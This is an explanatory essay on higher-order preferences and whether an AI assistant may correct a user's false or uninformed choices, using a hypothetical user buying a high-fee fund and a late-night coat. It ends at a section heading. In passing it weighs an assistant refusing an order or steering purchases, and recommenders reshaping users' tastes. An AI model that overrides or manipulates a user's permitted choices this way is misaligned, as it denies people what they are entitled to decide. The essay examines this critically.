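# Higher-order preferences as a basis for AI correcting a user's false or uninformed preferences

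## Preferences about preferences, and the proposal that AI should serve them

A higher-order preference, sometimes called a meta-preference, is a preference about one's own preferences. A first-order preference is between things or actions, such as a smoker's preference for smoking over not smoking. If the same smoker wishes that cigarettes had no appeal, that wish is a higher-order preference because it is about the preference for smoking. Higher-order preferences can also concern how a person's preferences are formed, or which of them should guide the person's actions. For instance, most people would rather choose a pension based on true beliefs than false ones, even if they have never put it that way.

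Philosophers and economists began writing about such preferences in the 1970s, mostly to explain free will and moral commitment. Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want or as they ought to, took them up later for a practical reason. An AI system that does whatever people ask, or gives them more of whatever they click on, will sometimes serve a preference that the person would disown, because it rests on a mistake or because the person is trying to get rid of it. Overriding a preference like this on the developer's view of the good life is also a problem. But if the user herself holds the standard by which her preference counts as a mistake, a system that points out or corrects the mistake applies her standard rather than the developer's.

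According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the dominant practice in alignment research assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI systems should align with them. Higher-order preferences matter more under this assumption, because when they conflict with a person's first-order preferences, no one can follow the instruction "satisfy her preferences" without first deciding which ones to satisfy.

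### Frankfurt's addicts

Most of the vocabulary comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who published "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" in 1971. Frankfurt wanted to know what separates persons from other creatures. Animals have desires, and some of them seem to deliberate. What they seem unable to do, he thought, is to want to have different desires from the ones they have. (Frankfurt wrote of desires where an economist would write of preferences, but his cases carry over: an addict who takes the drug, given the choice, prefers taking it to leaving it.)

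Frankfurt then distinguished second-order desires from second-order volitions. His example is a physician who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what craving the drug was like. The physician wants to want the drug, which is a second-order desire, but he has no wish to take it and might sensibly put it out of his own reach before the craving arrives. He therefore lacks a second-order volition, which is wanting a certain desire to be the one that actually moves one to act. Frankfurt used the word "will" for the desire that does move a person, so a second-order volition is a preference about what one's own will should be. Such a volition presupposes the desire it favours. Someone who wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work must already want to concentrate to some degree, though perhaps too weakly to act on it.

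Frankfurt compared three addicts with the same physical dependence. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to be the one that moves him. He always loses this struggle, and can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The "wanton" addict may have the same two desires, and may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he does not care which desire moves him. Frankfurt counted all animals and very young children as wantons, and thought that adults sometimes act wantonly. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. On Frankfurt's account, his will is not free, since the craving would move him whatever he wanted. He still takes the drug freely, because he wants that craving to move him.

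All three men take the drug, so an observer who recorded only their consumption would have the same evidence about each man's revealed preference, the economists' term for a preference inferred from behavior. Yet keeping the drug away would give the unwilling addict the outcome he sides with but thwart the willing addict. The wanton has no higher-order preference to serve, so a helper would need some other reason to step in.

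The unwilling addict's second-order volition concerns only which desire moves him to act. He may also want the craving gone, but the volition does not require that. It would be satisfied if he still had the craving but acted on his desire to abstain, and a person can want to keep a desire without wanting to act on it.

Frankfurt also claimed less for second-order volitions than some who borrow the idea. They need not be moral judgments, and a person may form them capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. They also need not involve deliberation, since some people want to be kind and are kind without struggle or reflection. People can deceive themselves about their second-order desires as well as their first-order ones, and if their second-order desires conflict badly enough, they may have no second-order volition at all. There can also be third-order desires, and higher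 orders without limit, though Frankfurt thought that a person who identifies decisively with one first-order desire leaves no further question open. These complications apply to any proposal that an AI system serve higher-order preferences. Some users will have no such preference on the matter at hand, or two that conflict, or one that they adopted on a whim.

### Rankings of preferences, and rankings of rankings

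Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on the theory of rational decision, gave the idea a notation in "Preference among Preferences" (1974). As Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains, Jeffrey treats "pref" as a connective: it joins two sentences and makes a new sentence. Let S stand for "I smoke" and A for "I abstain". The smoker's first-order preference is then

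S pref A.

Since this is itself a sentence, it can stand on either side of another "pref". The smoker who would rather be without the preference also satisfies

(A pref S) pref (S pref A),

that is, he prefers preferring abstinence to preferring cigarettes. The two lines do not contradict each other, because the first compares two actions and the second compares two states of mind. Repeating the step gives preferences of the third order and beyond. On this treatment a higher-order preference is no more mysterious than an ordinary one. It ranks two ways the world could be, and the ways happen to differ in what the person wants.

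The notation doesn't specify whether preferring a preference means wanting to have the taste or only wanting to act as if one had it. *Preference over preferences*, a paper in economic theory, takes the second reading, in which a person who prefers preferring x to y values the act of willingly giving up y for x. This reading is close to Frankfurt's volitions, and it has the advantage that a person's conduct can be evidence for or against such a preference. *Stanovich on CEV*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong about the psychologist Keith Stanovich, raises a harder problem. Stanovich uses the same example of a smoker who says he would prefer not to want cigarettes. Those words could express a real second-order preference, which can then compete with the craving as a motive, or merely a belief that it is good to think smoking is bad.

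In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen criticized his discipline for usually giving a person a single preference ordering and using it to represent their interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done and their actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked, and he answered that a person who had no use for these distinctions would be a bit of a fool. The economist John Harsanyi had already allowed each person two orderings, one ethical and one subjective. According to the commentary *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen considered this an advance but objected that two orderings give no basis for choosing when they require incompatible actions. He proposed ranking the orderings themselves: "We need to consider rankings of preference rankings to express our moral judgments."

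Suppose a person can save her money, spend it on herself or give it away. There are six ways to put these options in strict order, and one of them describes how she behaves. A ranking of rankings sorts the six by how good it would be to have each of them, and the ordering she acts on may come fourth. This can be more informative than a single ideal because it also shows which of two imperfect orderings is the better one to have. Jeffrey's notation compares one preference with another, while Sen compares whole orderings in order to capture moral commitment. Frankfurt's broader notion suits an everyday assistant better, because a person can want to want fewer shoes without thinking that shoes are wrong.

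### Guilty pleasures

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, applied these ideas to recommender systems, the software that selects which films, posts or products a person sees. A recommender trained to maximise engagement has an incentive to change what its users like, because users with predictable tastes are easier to serve. Earlier researchers had tried to remove this incentive. One group proposed serving each user according to the preferences they would have had if they had never used the system. Another penalised the system for "unnatural" shifts in preferences, defining natural shifts as those that would follow from randomly selected recommendations.

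Ashton and Franklin object that both remedies ignore whether the user minds. Some people are glad that a recommender changed their taste, and nothing in the causal history of the change separates the welcome shifts from the unwelcome ones. Only the user's higher-order preferences do that. The paper sorts the possibilities into four:

| | The person likes the thing | The person dislikes the thing |
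|---|---|---|
| Likes having this attitude | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having this attitude | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Someone who enjoys a film but wishes he didn't has a guilty pleasure. Someone who dislikes exercise, and dislikes that about herself, has a guilty hatred. A vegetarian who has come to find meat disgusting, and is glad of it, would have a righteous hatred.

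The table records a person's attitudes at one moment, and Ashton and Franklin add two kinds of preference that it leaves out. The first is about what to prefer in the future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. Wanting to change a preference is different from feeling guilty about it, since a person can be content to keep a guilty pleasure. The second is about how preferences change. People mostly welcome changes in taste that come from learning or experience, but object to changes that someone else engineers without permission, even if the resulting taste is the same.

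Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders consult their users. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could seek consent first, much as film classification warns viewers before they watch. It could also show users what it has inferred. If it had concluded from someone's viewing that he likes 1970s musicals, it could ask him whether this was right and discard the conclusion as an anomaly if he disagreed. Ashton and Franklin argue from examples and report no experiment. Their proposal also relies on the claim that higher-order preferences are more stable than others. A fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants to eat right now without changing the wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change both. If higher-order preferences had no such stability, there would be little point in using them to correct a craving. Ashton and Franklin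 concede that a recommender could get round the safeguard by changing the higher-order preferences themselves.

### One user, two requests

To help judge the proposal, suppose Dana uses an AI assistant that can look things up, make purchases and move money for her.

In her first request, Dana tells the assistant to put 10,000 dollars of savings into a fund. She picked it because she believes its yearly fee is 0.1%, but the fee is 1.5%. If the fund earns 5% a year before fees, after thirty years she will have about 28,000 dollars, rather than the roughly 42,000 she would have with a 0.1% fee. She would not choose the fund if she knew the true fee, so her preference for it is a false preference, meaning one that a person holds only because they believe something untrue. A person with an uninformed preference believes nothing untrue but lacks a relevant fact, and would change the preference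 on learning it. Dana's preference would have been uninformed if she had never thought about fees.

In her second request, close to midnight, Dana asks the assistant to help her find and order a winter coat. She often shops at this hour. She also wants to be someone who saves, and has told the assistant so. She knows the price and her bank balance, so her desire for the coat doesn't rest on a factual mistake.

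Higher-order preferences play different roles in the two requests. With the fund, Dana's choice already conflicts with her first-order preferences, since she wants her savings to grow and the fee will reduce them. Her higher-order preference that her choices rest on true beliefs adds a reason to think she would want to hear about the error. With the coat, the higher-order preference is the only reason to question the purchase, since the customer wants the coat and can pay for it.

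The higher-order preference in the second request is also less clear. "I want to be someone who saves" might express a second-order volition, in which case Dana wants her desire to save to determine what she does tonight. It might equally express a second-order desire like the physician's, a wish to feel the desire to save without any settled view about whether it should outweigh her desire for the coat. Her sentence is also consistent with late-night shopping being a guilty pleasure that she may want to keep.

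### What an AI could be aligned with

Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, lists six things that an AI system could be built to follow in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Each addresses a difficulty with the one before. The first two columns below give his list, and the other two apply it to Dana.

| Target | The system does what... | The fund | The coat |
|---|---|---|---|
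| Instructions | the user tells it to do | Buys the fund | Helps her order |
| Expressed intentions | the user means it to do | Checks with her, if it can tell that she meant to buy a cheap fund | Helps her order |
| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour shows she prefers | Follows her past choices, mistakes included | Helps, and may suggest a scarf |
| Informed preferences | the user would want if rational and informed | Tells her the fee or finds a cheaper fund | Unclear, since she already knows the facts |
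| Interests | is objectively best for the user | Steers her to a cheaper fund | Discourages her, if saving would be better for her |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Probably tells her the fee | Depends on whose values |

Gabriel objects to having AI follow instructions by citing King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Intentions are a better guide, but a person can form them on bad information, and Gabriel asks what a system should do when its user lacks important facts. A system cannot infer people's goals from their revealed preferences without assumptions about how rational they are, because many different sets of goals would explain the same behaviour. Revealed preferences are also morally flawed as a guide, because people choose things that harm them out of ignorance or addiction, or because they discount the future steeply, and people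 who have had few opportunities may learn to want little.

Relying on informed preferences avoids many errors that come from ignorance and poor reasoning. Gabriel points out a drawback, which is that the system has to apply a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences it observes. This step, which philosophers call idealisation, replaces what a person prefers with what they would prefer under better conditions. Idealisation also doesn't rule out self-destructive aims, because full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end. An objective account of the user's interests would rule such aims out, and Gabriel thinks that people broadly agree on the core of well-being, which includes health, security and social relationships. But something can be in a person's interest and still be wrong, as theft sometimes is. He therefore favours principles drawn from some set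 of values, which can combine direction by the user with fixed limits. He then asks how people who disagree could choose such principles fairly.

Higher-order preferences are not on the list. They could be a seventh target, but they fit better as the user's own way of choosing among the six. Somebody has to decide how the corrective lens should work, and if Dana wants her choices to rest on true beliefs, she has already asked for at least part of the correction that takes a system from revealed to informed preferences. Information alone doesn't settle the case of the coat, and the next target in the table would have the assistant judge what is good for her. Her wish to be a saver gives the assistant a standard that is more demanding than her choices but still her own. Gabriel's last target is close to this when the individual defines it, but Dana's wish need not be a moral one.

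The same reasoning can count against correcting a user. She may prefer that an assistant follow her instructions without volunteering its observations, which is also a higher-order preference because it concerns which of her preferences the assistant should act on. A system meant to serve higher-order preferences has to respect this kind as well as those that allow it to interfere.

### The argument and its premises

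Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. The proposal is meant to let AI correct a user's preferences without paternalism.

1. Dana endorses a standard for her own preferences.
2. The preference behind her request fails that standard.
3. Where the two conflict, Dana's will lies with the standard.
4. So an assistant that corrects the preference serves Dana's own will.
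5. To serve a person's own will is not paternalistic.
6. So the correction is not paternalistic.

Statements 4 and 6 follow from the others, which leaves four premises for the later steps to test. Premise 1 is partly a question of evidence, since the assistant has to learn what Dana endorses from what she says and does. It also matters where her endorsement came from, because an assistant that talks to her every day could help produce the standard it then applies. Premise 1 would then be true but would not support the argument.

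Premise 2 needs an account of which preferences count as false or uninformed. This is harder to give in general than in the case of the fund, because most choices rest on many beliefs, and some errors in those beliefs make no difference to the choice. The premise also needs a method for the assistant to notice the conflict in an actual request and describe it to Dana in a form that she can confirm or reject.

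Premise 3 looks obvious in the case of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but much less so in the case of the coat. Philosophers have long disputed whether the higher-order preference should prevail. Bruckner, in *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality*, denies that second-order preferences trump first-order ones. If they don't, Dana at midnight has two competing preferences, and an assistant that backs the thrifty one is taking a side.

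The definition of paternalism exposes a gap in premise 5. Dana can endorse saving without consenting to be held to it, just as a man can want to lose weight and still resent a friend who moves the bread out of his reach. How much the gap matters depends on what "correct" means. The assistant could state the true fee and then buy the fund if she still wants it. It could also ask whether she wants to wait a day before buying the coat, list cheaper coats first, or refuse to place the order. Stating the fee hardly interferes with her, while refusing the order plainly does, so the argument has to be assessed separately for each response.

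Even a sound argument would show only that the correction is not paternalistic. Only experiments and follow-up with real users can determine whether Dana ends up with more savings or with fewer choices that she regrets.

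## Deciding which preferences count as false or uninformed

To tell Dana that her preference fails her own standard, an assistant needs an account of what counts as failing. Recommender systems act on the preferences of billions of people, but Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that research on these systems lacks an explicit and coherent theory of which preferences bear on a person's welfare. They also argue that this research relies on economic ideas that behavioural research has since contradicted. Philosophers and economists have worked on the question for longer, mostly to say what is good for a person. An assistant needs a narrower account because it has to find a specific fault in a particular request.

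### Kinds of defect

People who call a preference mistaken may have any of six complaints in mind, and each needs different evidence.

| Defect | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Dana thinks her fund charges 0.1% a year, and it charges 1.5% | The published fee |
| Missing fact | Dana never thought about fees | The published fee, and her reaction to it |
| Faulty reasoning | Dana knows the fee is 1.5% a year but counts it as a single charge of 150 dollars | Redoing the sum |
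| Passing impulse | A hungry worker orders a chocolate bar for next week | A different choice when he isn't hungry |
| Adapted preference | Someone who could never afford to study decides that study is a waste of time | What she wants once she can afford it |
| Induced preference | A shopper wants a brand after months of targeted advertising | Where the wish came from, and whether she minds |

The line between false beliefs and missing facts is not sharp. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that the two of them are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. Her preference is false if she believes they are compatible, and uninformed if she has never considered the question. The difference matters mainly because an assistant would have to contradict her in the first case but only add information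 in the second.

It is harder to show that an impulse is a mistake. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch. Today's hunger seems a poor reason for wanting something different next week, but the inconsistency doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake. In another experiment the paper describes, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it back. Here too, the difference doesn't show which valuation was wrong, or whether either was.

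The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named adapted preferences after the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In Elster's account, the fox's tastes shift without his noticing, whereas in what Elster called character planning, a person deliberately learns to want what she can have. Both processes may end in the same contentment, so contentment alone doesn't reveal a defect. Induced preferences raise a similar problem. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites an argument that changing a person's preference by unconscious methods is wrong because it leaves her unable to understand correctly why she has it. But some people are glad of such a change, as Ashton and Franklin pointed out about recommender systems, so the history of a preference counts against it only if the person minds that history.

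None of these complaints applies to a merely unusual taste. In *Respect for what?*, the philosopher Grill imagines a woman who always prefers a trendy jacket to a windproof one, even on a hike. Her preference is false if she thinks the trendy jacket keeps out the wind. If she knows it doesn't and wants to wear it anyway, she has a taste that few hikers share, and Grill thinks a friend lending her a jacket has some reason to lend her the trendy one. An assistant may reasonably treat rarity as a reason to check, since few people knowingly pay fifteen times the fee they could have paid. But once Dana has confirmed that she knows the fee and has some reason to pay it, the assistant should give no weight to how rare her choice is.

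### The fund worked through

If a fund earns 5% a year before fees and charges a yearly fee *f*, then 10,000 dollars grows in twenty years to

10,000 × (1.05 − *f*)²⁰.

With a fee of 0.1% this comes to about 26,000 dollars, and with a fee of 1.5% to about 19,900. Suppose Dana chose her fund over a rival that holds the same shares and charges 0.3%, which would leave her with about 25,100 dollars. She expected to gain nearly 1,000 dollars by her choice, but she will lose more than 5,000.

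Dana wants more savings rather than less, and there is nothing wrong with that aim. She prefers her fund to the rival because of this aim and her belief about the fee. Her preference is false because correcting that belief, and changing nothing else about her, would reverse the preference but not the aim. An assistant can use the same test to decide which errors to ignore. If the true fee were 0.12%, her belief would still be untrue, but she would end up with about 25,900 dollars and would still prefer her fund. Her preference would also not be false if she had picked a fund that leaves out tobacco companies and was willing to give up several thousand dollars for that, because it would not depend on her error about the fee.

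Even sceptics about correcting preferences accept cases of this sort. Infante and colleagues mention energy markets in which competing suppliers sell an identical product on different tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. They allow that an economist may reasonably model this as a mistake, because the prices rank the options however the customer sees them, whereas no such ranking exists for apples and chocolate bars.

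Both versions of the test so far ask what Dana would prefer if she knew better. Grill offers a way to reach the same verdict from her actual preferences. He asks which of a person's preferences could be satisfied together, given the facts. His example is Oedipus, who preferred Jocasta to every other woman as a wife and also preferred every other woman to his mother. Since Jocasta was his mother, no marriage could satisfy both preferences. Grill would restore consistency by dropping the fewest and weakest preferences, measuring a preference's strength by what the person would sacrifice for it. Dana's preference for her fund over the rival conflicts with her preference for larger savings. She would have given up at most about 1,000 future dollars to have her fund, and the larger savings are worth over 5,000 to her, so Grill's method drops her preference for the fund.

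Grill's test is more permissive in one respect. Someone who prefers to stay indoors because of an imagined storm has a false preference, but it passes the test because he can in fact stay indoors. Under this test, an assistant would leave him alone unless he also wanted a walk that he was missing. That may be reasonable when the error doesn't keep him from anything he wants.

### From a factual mistake to a higher-order preference

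Dana wants the fund and is happy to want it, so her preference would be a righteous pleasure in Ashton and Franklin's table. Unlike the choice of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, hers conflicts only with a first-order aim, so a factual mistake is not in itself a conflict between orders of preference.

Dana's mistake bears on her higher-order preferences because she wants her choices to rest on true beliefs. For any two options, she would rather not prefer one if knowing the relevant facts would reverse her preference. This covers fund fees even if she has no opinion about them. Her wish for larger savings would often be enough to justify an assistant telling her the fee. The general preference is useful when the assistant can't see her aims clearly, or when she has never considered that kind of error. But it can support correction only to the extent that users actually have it.

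Grill thinks everyone strives to be coherent and informed, and writes that "these aspirations are not optional" for anyone who is even somewhat rational. This claim has some merit, because it is hard to believe something while regarding it as false. A person who learns that the fee is 1.5%, for example, cannot simply go on believing that it is 0.1%.

A person can want their beliefs to be true without wanting to learn every relevant fact. Some people with a family history of Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable condition, choose not to take the test that would tell them whether they will develop it. The result would bear on their plans about children, work and money, so some of their present preferences may well be uninformed, but they know this and still prefer not to find out. Parents who don't want to learn a baby's sex, and readers who don't want to hear how a novel ends, make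 the same choice at lower stakes. Other people would rather keep a comforting belief than have it examined. A patient may tell her doctor that she doesn't want figures because she suspects her own estimate is too hopeful. People may therefore want true beliefs on some subjects but not others, and an assistant that assumed they always want them would be replacing the user's standard with its own.

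It also leaves open who decides what is true. Grill discusses an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs a blood transfusion. Many Witnesses refuse transfusions, and many believe that they will live for ever in a future paradise on earth. Grill holds that this paradise will not come, so the preference for living in it cannot be satisfied and doesn't count. Without it, the wish to recover may outweigh the wish to refuse blood. He concludes that there is some reason to give the transfusion even against the patient's choice, though he also counts her choice and her actual preferences as reasons against it. The patient may want true beliefs as much as Grill does, but she thinks she already has them. Her higher-order preference doesn't authorise someone else to apply it using beliefs that she rejects. In the fund example, Dana and the assistant can both look at the published fee, and the correction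 is hers largely because she would accept that fee as settling the matter.

### What a fully informed self would want

Several philosophers and economists have tried to define a person's good, or their rational desires, by what they would want if they knew everything relevant. In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly confronts the desire with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. John Harsanyi's 1982 version uses the preferences a person would have if they had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

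Peter Railton, another American philosopher, added a step in 1986. On his account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation while fully and vividly informed and free of errors in reasoning. The step is needed because an informed self has different needs from the actual person. A Dana who already knew every fund's fee would not want to look fees up, but she would want the real Dana to do so. Railton's account relies on a higher-order preference, because it defines a person's good by what she would want herself to want. But that preference belongs to a hypothetical Dana, while the proposal for AI assistants relies on preferences the real Dana has.

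One difficulty with Brandt's procedure is that enough vivid repetition might put people off almost anything, including harmless pleasures. Brandt answered that a desire counts as irrational only to the extent that the procedure would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that this changes nothing, because what "would actually" happen under a procedure that nobody has undergone is still hypothetical. In *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988), David Velleman raised another difficulty, arguing that how a fact moves a person depends on how she pictures it, and that there may be no single correct picture. Dana's excess fee can be described as 1.4 percentage points, 6,100 dollars over twenty years, or nearly a quarter of her final savings, and all three descriptions give her reason to avoid the fund. But if the coat costs 200 dollars, that could be two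 weeks of groceries or 50 cents a day over 400 days of wear, and one true description might put her off while the other leads her to buy it.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach unworkable. Gwern reconstructs the argument in the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*. An informed self who advises a person has to judge whole lives that the person might lead, but some of what matters about a life can be learned only by living it. If the adviser lives every possible life in turn, she brings what she learned in the earlier ones into the later ones, so she is no longer much like the person who would lead them. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts at different times may disagree, and there is no rule for choosing which to follow.

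Connie Rosati made two related objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. First, a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and an ideal adviser may care about other things. For example, the adviser needs empathy to understand how a person's blunt remarks hurt her friends. If the person has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Rosati also doubted that such an adviser is possible. Appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different character from appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness, so an adviser who could fully appreciate both might have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

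Defenders mostly reply that the critics ask too much. Gwern rejects the assumption that the informed self must never err, since every ethical theory would fail somewhere on that standard. Gwern also reports Stephen Campbell's suggestion that a rough ranking of lives, compared in pairs, can be accurate without being perfectly precise. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know. If it means something more modest, such as everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the result. Rosati also complains that these theories identify a person with her current motives and so cannot deal with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. In effect, this includes higher-order preferences in the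 information the adviser starts from. Fumagalli (2025), in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, offers a qualified defence against the most influential objections.

An assistant should use the modest version, since it doesn't need to know how Dana would rank all possible lives before mentioning a fee. But it still has to choose which facts are relevant. Grill objects that there are indefinitely many facts a person could learn, any of which might change what she wants, and that the ideal person who knew them all could be a stranger to the actual one. He adds that full information doesn't guarantee coherent preferences. An assistant that picks a few of these facts to mention may be steering Dana without saying anything untrue.

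David Enoch, whom a reader quotes beneath Gwern's post, asks the more basic question of why anyone should improve the conditions in which a person forms her preferences if those preferences settle what is good for her. People check a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were the correct time, they wouldn't have this reason to check it. Higher-order preferences suggest an answer. Even if there is no independent truth about Dana's good for her preferences to track, she may still want them to rest on facts, and her wanting this would be the reason to correct them.

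### No inner chooser to recover

The objections so far concern an informed self that philosophers openly describe as imaginary. Behavioural economists, who study how real choices depart from the textbook model of rational choice, often treat a similar self as already present in each person. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein want to steer people towards choices that make them better off "as judged by themselves". They consider a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call the search for what people would have chosen under those conditions "preference purification". They argue that this approach treats a human being as an error-free reasoner, the "inner rational agent", trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

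Their main argument concerns Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. Since the position of the food has nothing to do with his interests, someone purifying his preferences would treat at least one of these choices as an error and look for the underlying preference. SuperReasoner is an imagined person with Joe's tastes and feelings, Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every available fact. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no calculation that tells him how to weigh health against enjoyment. If his reasoning leaves the matter open and he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So Joe might choose exactly the same way even after all his errors were removed.

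Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking. Infante and colleagues argue that reflective thinking evolved later and seems mainly to assist automatic thinking when it runs into difficulty. There is therefore no reason to assume that reflective thinking could produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself, as purification requires of its inner agent.

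They also discuss a case in which someone did correct his own preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found the modern theory of rational choice, considered two pairs of gambles that the economist Maurice Allais had put to him. He preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. His own theory ruled this combination out. To see why, he rewrote the gambles as prizes in a lottery with 100 tickets:

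| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize whichever gamble Savage takes, so only tickets 1 to 11 can matter. On those tickets, the two pairs are identical. Savage asked himself whether he would exchange a guaranteed $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of winning $2,500,000. He found that he would not, so he switched to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

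Savage is a very good example of a person revising a preference by his own higher-order standard. He wanted his preferences to obey his axioms, and found it intolerable that they didn't. But he couldn't tell from the axioms which of the two conflicting preferences to give up. He decided by consulting his taste in a third situation, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this was the only correct way to decide. Someone else with the same axioms could have kept Gamble 4 and switched to Gamble 2. If an assistant had announced in advance which preference was Savage's real one, it would have been guessing, and there may not yet have been a right answer.

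The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended purification with a version of Joe who cares about his health and appearance, deeply regrets his sugar binges, and so surely prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe may also think that small pleasures matter and that people can stick too rigidly to old resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might equally have regretted having to eat fruit if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake. His regret at the mirror shows that he weighs things differently there, but it takes a further argument to show that he weighs them correctly there. Similarly, Dana may weigh things differently when she looks at her bank statement in the morning than when she looks at coats near midnight, and it would take a further argument to show that her morning judgment is the correct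 one.

### Who sets the conditions

One possible solution is to let the person's own higher-order preferences determine which conditions for forming a preference count, so that nobody else has to discover the correct ones. Franklin and colleagues note that many fields define idealised preferences as those a person would have after rational reflection, with full information, no pressure and enough time, but add that "those requirements are themselves meta-preferences". For someone who feels that her true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of her life, and that a week of calm reflection would only make her abandon them, calm reflection would be the wrong condition.

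This deals well with some of the earlier objections. It gives Enoch a reason for idealising at all, and it partly meets Rosati's demand that a person's good connect with what she cares about, because she already holds the standard. It also removes the need for an inner agent with perfect reasoning. Dana's wish to base her choices on true beliefs is an ordinary psychological fact about her, and an assistant can ask her about it.

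It is less effective against the argument about Joe. Infante and colleagues reply that if Joe is asked which context best represents his true self, his answer is likely to depend on the context in which he gives it. He will say that he is most himself when he is resolute if he is asked in front of the mirror, but he may say when he is spontaneous if he is asked in the cafeteria. Asking Joe for the conditions therefore moves the problem from his preferences about food to his preferences about himself, and the same objection would apply at the next level up. Higher-order preferences can also have the defects they are meant to identify. If Dana wants the assistant to disregard her late-night wishes only because she wrongly believes that she regrets most of her late-night purchases, that higher-order preference is itself false.

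Moving the problem to higher-order preferences helps only if they vary less with context than the choice does. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule for ordinary choices, which Infante and colleagues describe: respect a person's preference between two things where it stays the same however the choice is presented, and accept ambiguity where it doesn't. The rule could also apply to higher-order preferences. Joe would want to know that the cake contained something he was allergic to, whether he was in the cafeteria or at the mirror. Dana would want to hear that her fund charged 1.5%, whether she was looking at a bank statement or at coats, unless she had asked not to be told such things. In these cases the higher-order preference is the same in both contexts, so Franklin and colleagues' reply answers the objection. But whether Dana thinks midnight is a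 good time to decide on a coat may depend on which of the two she is looking at. If so, the reply only moves the objection up a level, and the assistant has no agreed standard for calling the purchase a mistake.

Faulty reasoning falls on both sides of this line. Dana would accept in any mood that a yearly fee is not a single charge, but Savage's axioms didn't determine which gamble he should give up. A person may object to how an adapted or induced preference came about and still have no settled view of what she would want otherwise. She may never have had an earlier preference that removing the influence could restore.

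An assistant sometimes has to act anyway. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must treat an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor can fit a consistent model to those answers and act on the result. Infante and colleagues don't object to this if the doctor regards it as "regularising" untidy data and doesn't claim to have found what the patient really wanted. They also point out that people who know their choices shift with context might still want those who act for them to respect the choices as made. Similarly, an assistant that can't reach Dana before a deadline might apply a fixed rule to her conflicting instructions. This would let it make a workable decision for her, but wouldn't give it grounds to tell her afterwards that she had been mistaken.

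## Whether the higher-order preference should prevail

Dana wants the coat and also wants to be someone who saves. According to the argument's third premise, saving is what she wills, because she judges her other preferences by it. But it isn't obvious why a preference about another preference should overrule it, when an email about another email doesn't. Dana might also dislike how anxious she is about money and wish she cared less about being someone who saves, which would be a third-order preference. If the higher-order preference always prevailed, this one would favour buying the coat.

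### Watson's objection

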